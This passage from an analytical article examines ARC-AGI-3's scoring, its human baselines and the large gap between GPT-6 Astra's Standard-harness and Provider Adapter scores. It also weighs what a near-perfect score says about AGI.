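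ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Levels come in order, so the agent loses its chance at all the later ones too, and one that was slow to understand level 2 might have played level 3 well. The technical report calls the loss negligible because a level finished at five times the baseline would earn only 4%, but that reasoning holds only for the level where the agent was stopped.

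### What a score of 62.7% can mean

Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is an average of game scores like the one above, so it doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games. An agent that played every game as in the table would score 58.6% without finishing any of them. Another agent could finish every level of every game, taking about 26% more actions than the baseline on each level, and score roughly 63%.

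*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 solved all seven levels of the game tn36 and scored 74.98% on it. The agent solved four of the nine levels in another game, wa30, and scored 9.11%.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent whose score was closer to Astra's total. The agent cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games, or 78%, and scored 59.4%. It was fast enough to earn the maximum of 115% on 62% of the levels it cleared. It lost much of its score on the 40 levels it never cleared, which count for more because they come late in their games.

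Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* notes that ARC Prize publishes only overall scores for those. Nobody outside ARC Prize can calculate from the overall score how many games Astra solved.

### Changes since the launch

ARC Prize scored agents more strictly when it launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The baseline was the second-best human on each level, and no level could earn more than 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median human and raised the cap to 115%.

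ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two problems with the scoring. In at least one level, an early choice that a player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route, so the second-best score partly measured luck. And under a cap of 100%, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not get full marks for the game, even after easily beating it on every other level.

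According to ARC Prize, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The increase for AI models was bound to be small because their scores were close to zero. The changes matter more near the top of the scale. Under the new cap, an AI can score 100% without matching the median human's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means it matched or beat that efficiency on all of them. In the invented game, an agent with 115% on the first five levels could take 50 actions on the last one, where the baseline is 40, and still score 100% for the game.

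On the same day, ARC Prize replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compared the baselines before and after. The baseline rose by more than 2% in eleven of the fifteen games, and the combined baseline for those eleven rose 20%, from 6,597 actions to 7,926. Some of the increase comes from using a slower human and some may come from changes to the games, so public-game scores from before and after 14 April aren't directly comparable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no later change to the scoring, so the April rules presumably applied to Astra.

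### Public, semi-private and private games

ARC Prize divides the 135 games into a public set of 25, a semi-private set of 55 and a fully private set of 55, mainly to stop models from practising on the test.

The public set shows people what the games are like, but nothing stops anyone from downloading the games and training a model on them or writing software tailored to them. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

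Tuning to a few known games can greatly raise a model's scores on them without making it more capable in general. The technical report describes software that researchers at Duke University built around a language model with some of the public games in mind. The software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87. On bp35, another public game, the model scored 0% with or without the software.

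The semi-private set is for testing commercial models such as Astra. It reduces the chance that a model has seen the exact games before, but doesn't eliminate it, because ARC Prize has to send the games to the model through the company's servers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, but accepts that some of it may leak over time.

The fully private set guards against that leak. ARC Prize uses it for its competition, and very few trusted partners have access to it.

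A company can train on thousands of games similar to the secret ones, and ARC Prize believes this kind of training happened, on purpose or not, with its two earlier tests. Those tests used grids of numbers that stood for colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. The designers therefore gave ARC-AGI-3's hidden games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. This makes training on copies of the public games less useful, but a company could still invent a wide range of new games to train on.

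ARC Prize contradicts itself on which games are harder. The technical report describes the hidden games as much more difficult than the public ones, for both humans and AI. The testing policy, which must be newer because it mentions Astra, describes the public set as harder than the semi-private set. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark and 13.3% on the public set with ARC Prize's own software. These scores fit the technical report better, but they come from only one model. ARC Prize watches the gap between scores on the two sets for signs of leaks, which is hard to do without knowing which set should have the higher scores.

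### The human testers

ARC Prize says it tested about 500 people before the launch. The technical report gives the number as 486, and between them they tried 414 candidate games. They were members of the public, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person could try a game only once, and was prompted to finish after 20 minutes and made to stop after 30. Nobody told them that the study was related to AI.

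About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what the foundation means by saying humans can solve 100% of the games. That claim doesn't imply that one person could solve them all or that most people could solve any particular game.

The results for the public games show how much these claims differ. ARC Prize lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, while six of 13 solved ls20 and two of 14 solved bp35.

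In July 2026 OpenAI used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI was defending Sol's low scores at the time, so it had a reason to prefer a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because few attempts succeeded. A player who gets stuck earns nothing for the remaining levels, which carry the most weight. Nearly half of the people who complete a level are slower than the baseline, and the squared penalty can take away most of the level's value, while the fastest players gain at most 15%.

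Humans can solve every game, but an average tester scores about 48%. That figure may understate what people can do if they try hard. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people gave up long before the time limit, and $5 is a small incentive to keep going. The estimate also appears to be based on the public games, so it is only roughly comparable to Astra's scores on the semi-private ones.

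### Scores before Astra

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a preview competition with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture. It scored 12.58% and used about 256,000 actions. Language models did worse. Rudakov and colleagues found that an agent choosing moves at random solved six levels of the hidden games, while the best entry built on a language model solved five. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat by blind search.

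When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported scores of 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for xAI's Grok-4.20. The April revision of the technical report gives slightly different figures, with Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%, but every model still scores below 1%.

These scores mean that the best AI models of March 2026 mostly failed the tutorial levels or needed far more moves than people did. In a game with seven levels, the tutorial carries 1/28 of the weight, so an agent that solved only the tutorial in each such game, at the pace of the median human, would score about 3.6%.

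ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the gap as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." A forum commenter, momom2, objected that humans get 100% by definition, because they supply the baseline, and that ARC Prize had not analysed how the average person scores. The criticism is fair, because the slogan compares the combined best of a small group of people with the score of a single model. The gap was still real, since 48% is well over a hundred times 0.26%. Less than six months after the launch, Astra had scored above 48% with both of ARC Prize's harnesses.

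## Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize published both scores on the day OpenAI launched Astra, so the 62.7% was not a later correction. It gave both figures in the first line of its report. Its short announcement that day, as quoted by noze, began with the lower one: "Astra scores 63% on ARC-AGI-3, 99% via a new provider adapter harness".

Both scores used the same model, hidden games and scoring formula, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees during a test, what it can do and what carries over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal setup that is the same for every company's model and carries over only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so that the model can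 continue.

### One game in each harness

A language model has no memory of its own between requests. Each time the harness requests a move, it has to send all the information the model needs, because the model can't use anything left out.

The game s5i5 is a useful example because ARC Prize published some of the notes Astra wrote while playing it. The player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten or turn coloured mechanisms. With the Standard harness, one move would go roughly like this:

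1. The harness sends a prompt, the picture as a grid of numbers, and the actions Astra may take.
2. Astra works on the problem in private. Suppose it guesses that a patch of colour is a button, thinks of two other explanations, and decides that a click would settle the matter.
3. Astra replies with one action and any notes it wants to keep. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a click consists of an action name and two coordinates from 0 to 63.
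4. The harness makes the click, a mechanism turns, and the game returns a new picture.
5. The harness sends the next request, with the new picture, the record of earlier moves and Astra's notes. The reasoning from step 2 is not in it.

One of the published notes includes "rotate=(49,18)", which records where to click to turn a mechanism. If Astra writes that down, it has a record of what the control does when it makes its next move. Otherwise it has to work that out again from the pictures, and it may reconsider the two explanations it had already rejected because it has no record of rejecting them.

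Older pictures disappear too. In July, OpenAI said the version of the harness that tested GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full-size picture has 4,096 cells and takes at least one character per cell, so the model could look back over 42 pictures at most. Astra's published notes from s5i5 start at frame 219, when it was on level 8. Under that limit, the early levels would have dropped out of view long before, and a rule Astra discovered on level 1 would have survived only if Astra kept copying it forward. ARC Prize's September description gives no limit, so the details may have changed before Astra's test.

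ARC Prize encourages models to take notes. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8 in June, it rewrote the standard prompt to invite the model to carry context forward along with its move. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser than those of other models. Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" stands for a three-step plan.

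With the Provider Adapter, the first four steps are the same. In the fifth, OpenAI's system puts Astra's earlier reasoning back into the conversation. The developer triggers this by sending the ID of the model's previous response with the new request. Astra therefore chooses its next move with access to its reasons for clicking, its prediction of the result and the explanations it hasn't ruled out. OpenAI's system stores this reasoning, and ARC Prize can't read it.

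Each compaction can still leave out details, such as why a fix failed, as OpenAI's launch post says in a passage about coding. But an incomplete summary of the first seven levels is much better than no record of them.

OpenAI found that with retained reasoning on, Sol spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. It also became much better at learning over time and following a coherent strategy.

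### Scores and costs by reasoning effort

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. The table gives ARC Prize's scores and costs, with the gap between the two harnesses added.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
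| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores are the best in each column, so they compare max effort in one harness with high effort in the other. The gap is 35.9 points when both harnesses use max effort and 45.1 points when both use high effort. OpenAI's launch tables also give each model's best score at any effort. This may explain why early copies of the launch materials had 98.6%, the adapter's score at max effort.

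ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could easily be luck. The gap between the harnesses is far too large to be luck, and it appears at all six effort levels.

Reasoning effort affected scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter, where the best and worst scores are 3.2 points apart. A natural explanation is that Astra needed a lot of reasoning in the Standard harness mainly to redo reasoning it had just lost.

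However, the bottom row doesn't quite fit this explanation. With effort set to none, there should be little or no hidden reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Perhaps compaction contributes more than one would guess, or perhaps the setting doesn't switch off everything the adapter preserves. ARC Prize gave no separate scores for the two features, so we can't tell from its table.

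It is also odd that Astra did worse at low effort than at none in the Standard harness. One possible reason is that with hidden reasoning switched off, the model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it does some of that work in hidden reasoning, which is lost. This is a guess, and a single run at each effort level is weak evidence for it.

#### Why the better runs cost less

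The adapter scored higher and was between 34% and 60% cheaper at every effort level. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, and model makers charge for the text in every request. At Astra's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), a request with 175,000 input tokens costs $1.75 before any discount for repeated text. The harness makes a request for every move, so a model that understands the game saves money by finishing in fewer moves. A model that retains its reasoning also writes less before each move, which saves more because output costs five times as much as input. In OpenAI's test of Sol, the two settings cut output tokens to about a sixth.

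An agent that struggles with a level can be very expensive, because it keeps making requests until it solves the level or reaches the limit of five times the human baseline. This probably explains why lower effort cost more in the adapter column. The Standard run, however, cost less at low effort than at medium, perhaps because Astra got stuck early in so many games that ARC Prize stopped it before the cost rose further.

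ARC Prize also compared the harnesses on games that Astra solved with both at the same effort level. There were 167 such pairs of a game and an effort level, counting public and semi-private games. On these, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.66 times faster. The comparison leaves out games the Standard runs never solved, so the saving doesn't come only from failing less often. But it also leaves out the hardest games. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six effort levels, Astra solved only about a third of the 480 pairs in both harnesses.

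Even the cheaper runs were expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game and the 62.7% run about $475, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. All twelve runs, which together cost about $358,500, broke ARC Prize's rule that no semi-private run may cost more than $10,000. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still describe it as showing only systems that cost less than $10,000. ARC Prize was right to let the runs finish, because stopping them early would have made the scores reflect its budget rather than the model's ability, but it should have changed the rule.

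### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

In its launch post, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with "our responses API harness", which changes two settings. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The comparison with Sol therefore changes both the model and the harness, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

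OpenAI had published a better comparison on 29 July, five weeks before the launch. It tested Sol on the 25 public games, first with the official harness and then with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

On launch day, intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, called the scorecard "extremely misleading" and quoted a note from it in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the harness used for Astra. The footnote in OpenAI's launch post has no such estimate, but OpenAI revised the post after publishing it, so the note may have been in another version. If OpenAI did print the estimate, it kept the 7.8% in the table while indicating in a note that this was the wrong number to compare.

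| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate quoted by intenex) |
| Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the Standard harness for both models, Astra leads Sol by 55 points. With retained reasoning for both, it leads by about 70 points if the estimate is right, or about 62 using Sol's score on the public games, which are a different set. The unfair comparison in OpenAI's table implies a lead of 92 points, but Astra is also far ahead on any fair comparison.

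The 30.2% for Opus 5 has the same problem, since ARC Prize measured that score before it began reporting adapter scores. Astra's 62.7% is the nearest fair comparison.

### The case for each score

ARC Prize uses a common harness mainly so that models can be compared. If each company used its own software, a high score might reflect the skill of the engineers who wrote it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize wants to measure the model's general intelligence, without the human intelligence that goes into building a system for one task.

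The Standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down, which is a large part of doing any long job well. It provides all the information needed to solve each game and roughly the plain scratchpad that had impressed Brockman, but leaves the model to choose what to record. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under these conditions. That seems reasonable, because a person with a bad memory and a good notebook can get a lot done, and a system with abilities as broad as a human's ought to manage the same. Astra only partly succeeded under these conditions.

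There is a practical advantage as well. ARC Prize can read a model's notes and publish them, but it can't read the reasoning state.

OpenAI argues that the adapter matches how people use the model. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex keep that reasoning too. A harness that discards it tests the model under conditions it was not trained for and few customers would choose. OpenAI recommends comparing models on tests with both settings turned on.

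The human baseline provides another argument, and probably a better one. ARC Prize tries to give people and AI the same testing procedure, so that neither has extra information. ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by comparing its actions with those of human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. It is therefore a little strange to make that comparison with a model that has a record of its moves but not its earlier reasoning.

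The common harness may also have handicapped OpenAI's model more than Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's July result by ruling out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that were available to all developers using its API. He conceded that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. The Decoder took this as an admission that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet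 had therefore accepted the principle behind the adapter about a month before anyone outside OpenAI could have used it to promote Astra.

The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, because the people could remember their own reasoning. Only the 62.7% score can be used to compare Astra with a model that ARC Prize tested only in the Standard harness, but OpenAI used 99.9% for that comparison too.

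### Who made the adapter, and who can use it

On launch day, commentators generally described the adapter as OpenAI's. The programmer Simon Willison called it "OpenAI's custom" harness on his blog, and Buntz (2026), reporting both scores for R&D World, called it "OpenAI-specific". They were right that the features came from OpenAI, which designed retained reasoning and compaction and in July built a harness that used them on this test. According to Chollet, ARC Prize and OpenAI had also gone back and forth over how best to test the company's models, especially compaction.

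ARC Prize ran the tests and documents both harnesses in its open-source testing repository. Its launch report doesn't identify who wrote the adapter's code, but that matters less than what the code does, which outsiders can inspect.

Nothing suggests that the adapter contains anything specific to ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI states in a footnote that the two changes do not specifically target the test, and ARC Prize describes the adapter as only the maker's own tools for managing a long conversation. The adapter contains no game rules. By default, ARC Prize also gives models no web search or way to run code, and it promises to declare any exception.

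Harnesses built for the test are quite different. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one called Schema, which has the model write each game's mechanism as a computer program, test the program against what happens on the screen, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. Schema also reran every game on which Sol had scored below 80, at a higher effort, and kept the better score. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate setup where the model could run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote separate programs for finding its way, fighting guards and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and did not use them for either headline score.

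There is some confusion about whether customers can get the same setup. The headline of a report from The New Stack, listed by ClawBeat as *OpenAI will sell you Astra, but not the system that scored 98.6%* (2026), suggests that they can't. This is true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI sells access to Astra, but a customer who wants it to play these games also needs a program that sends it the pictures and carries out its moves.

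Developers can buy the features that raised the score, though. In its July post, OpenAI urged them to use the Responses API, retain reasoning and turn on compaction, and said its own products use these settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes how the score was used, but agrees that the adapter relies on documented features any developer can call. ARC Prize gives away the testing software, so a developer could repeat the experiment on the 25 public games, but not on the hidden ones. This would cost about $8,600 if the cost per game were the same as in the 99.9% run. Almost nobody could have done this on launch day, but developers got access within days.

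### Did the score come from the harness?

The table of scores gives TNW's headline some support. As the article points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to none than in the Standard harness at max effort. The score therefore depended more on what the harness preserved than on the effort setting.

The 99.9% score still depended on the model, so crediting it to "a harness, not the model" is wrong. The adapter preserves and condenses what the model has already seen and worked out, but it does not choose moves or explain games, so it can only help a model that has worked out something useful. With the same two settings, Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, a big improvement but still far below 99.9%.

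Changing the model raised scores more than changing the harness did, though Astra needed both changes to reach 99.9%. Switching from the Standard harness to retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for Sol on the public games and about 37 for Astra on the semi-private ones. Switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points in the Standard harness and between 60 and 70 with the two settings on. The comparison is rough because the figures mix different sets of games and Astra, having reached the top of the scale, could hardly have gained more.

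The headline would fit Schema better. Its designers built a method for these games into the software, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.35% without any change to the model. TNW mentions a similar case, in which Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia. These cases are why ARC Prize is wary of custom harnesses, and why it matters so much that the adapter is general.

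The body of TNW's article is more careful than its title, and concludes that "an assembled system" scored 99.9%. That is correct, but an assembled system also scored the 62.7%. A model can't play a game without software to show it the screen and press the keys, and somebody had to decide that the software used for the 62.7% would discard the model's reasoning.

### Results since September

Other models soon reached similar scores. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon and 96.37% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, was the first model to reach 100.00%, and ARC Prize confirmed the result, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

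That page gives one score per model and doesn't label the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the site Paktechstan about the foundation's yearly results, gives Standard scores for three of the models: 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest of any model. Fable's 97.72% is therefore presumably an adapter score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
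|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumed) | 16.5 |

Gemini 4 Argon depends even more on its adapter than Astra did, so a large gap between harnesses is not unique to OpenAI. Fable 5.2 depends on its adapter much less, plausibly because it takes better notes, though the scores alone can't confirm that. Each adapter uses its own maker's features, so Chollet's parity issue also arises in the adapter column.

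The adapter scores of these four models are within 2.5 points of each other, too close to rank the models on single runs. Their Standard scores span more than 31 points and rank them differently, with Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. OpenAI had good reason to object to the Standard harness in July, but by December that harness was more informative than the adapter for comparing the leading models.

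ARC Prize lists much lower scores for other models, including 10.05% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 5.81% for the best DeepSeek model, again without naming the harness. If those are Standard scores, an adapter might raise them a lot, as it did Sol's.

After Astra's launch, ARC Prize promised to report scores from both harnesses on its leaderboard and to label each clearly. But the *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and omits the 62.7% score.

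## Whether a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is evidence of AGI

Brockman never used the ARC-AGI-3 score to argue that AGI had arrived, but other people did. On launch day intenex, who had called OpenAI's scorecard misleading, still thought Astra was "effectively AGI", reasoning that it had passed the most famous test of progress towards AGI even after the test's designers had made it harder several times.

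That argument skips some steps. Taking the 99.9% as given, the full version would be:

1. Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.
2. A system with that score learns unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people do.
3. A system that learns these games so efficiently can learn any other skill a person can learn, just as efficiently.
4. A system that can do that is AGI.
5. Therefore Astra is AGI.

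The score supports the claim about games quite well, but extending that claim to every other human skill is much harder to defend, and ARC Prize declined to do so.

### ARC Prize's position

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". For anyone who accepts that definition, the only question is whether Astra has this ability.

ARC Prize called the results "a major milestone worth celebrating" and described Astra as a "step-function change", meaning a sudden jump. It also wrote that Astra had met the standard the test was meant to set, which was to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and reach a goal there without instructions. But it added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

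Its reason was that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. Both features make learning easier than it usually is outside a game. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one experiment can show what a click does. Someone learning to sell houses gets different results from the same pitch on different days, and has to work out how much was luck. A closed-ended game has fixed rules and a definite way to win. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 knows when it has found the goal because the next level appears, while many jobs never give such a clear signal.

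ARC Prize had already made this disclaimer when it launched the test in March, warning that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This makes solving them a requirement for AGI, but doesn't imply that any system that solves them is AGI. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so by ARC Prize's own account it hadn't fully met the requirement.

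The foundation has some stake in the answer, because its purpose is to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI and it would have little left to do if it announced that the gap had closed. Still, readers can easily check its point about the games by playing a few of them.

Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks the main remaining gap is invention. Astra can pursue a goal in an environment somebody else has designed, but Knoop sees no evidence yet that it can come up with the new concepts and research programmes that open up a field. ARC-AGI-4 will focus on this ability. Bauschard compares this gap with a thought experiment by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1910 could arrive at general relativity.

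Almost every human would fail Hassabis's test too, which shows that ARC Prize's definition is ambiguous. "Any skill a human can" might mean the skills of a typical adult or every skill that some human has acquired. On the second reading, AGI must be able to do what Einstein did, and Knoop's gap matters a great deal. The gap matters less if the standard is a typical adult.

### How efficiently Astra learned the games

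Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize predicted that even an AI that could solve a game would explore far more than a person and use many more actions. Instead, at max effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player.

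ARC Prize describes an almost binary pattern in the leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. Programs that search by brute force still waste many actions.

By this measure, Astra learns the games at least as efficiently as people. But the measure counts only experience inside the game, not other resources such as energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain would cost about 0.067 cents per game attempted. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, roughly half a million times as much. OpenAI's price also has to cover hardware and profit, so the energy gap is smaller than that, but electricity would have to make up only about one part in 500,000 of the price for the gap to close.

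Counting actions inside the game also leaves out what the player learned beforehand. According to Bauschard's summary, François Chollet, ARC Prize's other co-founder, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills given its prior knowledge and experience. If two players each solve a level in 20 actions, the scoring formula gives them the same score, even if one has practised on thousands of similar games. By Chollet's definition, the player without that practice has shown more intelligence.

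OpenAI has not disclosed how much practice of this kind Astra had. Its footnote that its changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3" refers to the harness settings, not to training. Human testers had practice too, since most adults have played some kind of game, so prior practice would be hard to measure fairly for either Astra or the testers.

In February, Chollet predicted that leading models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. He said scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted the test directly, as he believed they had with ARC-AGI-2. After Astra's launch, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and that the new models would challenge opinions people had formed using older ones. Other commenters quoted both remarks in the Hacker News thread that intenex started.

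Chollet was understandably impressed by how fast the scores rose. He had predicted that targeted training would produce a fast rise, but one would also expect it from a big improvement in general ability. Without knowing how OpenAI trained the model, it's hard to say how much of the rise came from each.

### The notes from s5i5

The scores show how many actions Astra took, and its notes give some idea of how it understood the games. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. A world model represents how an environment works, and an agent can use it to predict the results of its actions. In a symbolic world model, the objects and rules are explicit, as in algebra.

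ARC Prize's main example is s5i5, the game with coloured mechanisms that lengthen, shorten and turn. At frame 219, Astra's notes included "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". "L8" means level 8, and "hub q2" gives the position of a rotating hub in a numbering system that Astra made up. The arrow presumably shows which way the colour-8 mechanism points. The last part lists the mechanisms' lengths, and "14=1" means that the colour-14 mechanism is one unit long.

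A note from frame 235 maps each operation to a place on the screen. For example, "14+=(59,11)" means that a click at those coordinates lengthens the colour-14 mechanism. Astra had reduced a picture of up to 4,096 cells to a short, algebra-like problem consisting of the current state, the position of every control and an ordered plan of what to extend or retract.

Astra's notes for wa30, a game in which the player carries things, look quite different. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Astra apparently chose a notation to suit each game.

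These notes are good evidence against explanations of the score such as memorised moves or lucky clicking, because a player without some grasp of the rules would have no use for a table of which control does what. However, the notes, which give the clearest view of how Astra thinks, seem to come from the Standard harness, where it did worse.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, was delighted by the notes. For nearly a decade he had argued, often to a hostile reception, that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built symbolic world models. He also called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance.

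### From these games to other skills

Marcus questioned how robust Astra is, which he called "THE key question". Nobody knew how well its ability to build world models would hold up when conditions changed. He did not regard success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He thought Astra would do best in areas where a computer can check the answer. He called all of this very tentative until more was known about how Astra works and where its limits are. He also noted that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had seen the model early, and he expected the initial enthusiasm to cool.

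One could test robustness within the games by, for example, changing a rule halfway through a level or making a control fail one time in five, then checking whether Astra detected the change. ARC Prize's launch report describes no such experiment.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus to an earlier claim about AGI, describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do this with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are a far harder test of novelty than new photographs, because the rules change as well as the pictures. But every game is still a coloured grid with a handful of possible actions.

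The earlier ARC-AGI tests provide more direct evidence on whether success carries over. According to OpenAI's launch tables, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize had also designed to measure how well AI handles new problems. But on ARC-AGI-3, Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and only 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Despite its high scores on the earlier tests, it was far from learning unfamiliar things as well as people do.

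ARC-AGI-3 is a broader test than those two, since the agent has to explore and find the goal for itself. Astra's score is therefore better evidence of AGI than Sol's was. But near-mastery of ARC-AGI-2 was such a poor predictor of performance on the next test by the same designers that it is hard to be confident that mastery of ARC-AGI-3 extends to law, nursing or running a shop.

Toby Walsh made a similar objection. He told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is only one part of human intelligence. Fluid intelligence is psychologists' term for the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. The designers kept language and cultural knowledge out of the games, which makes the test fairer but also narrower, so a perfect score can't show that a system understands a joke or knows when a colleague is upset.

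Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". He is also confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure would be weak evidence that Astra isn't AGI. Plenty of intelligent adults can't do things that children find easy, such as picking up an accent. A long list of unrelated failures would be much stronger evidence.

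### The ten tasks

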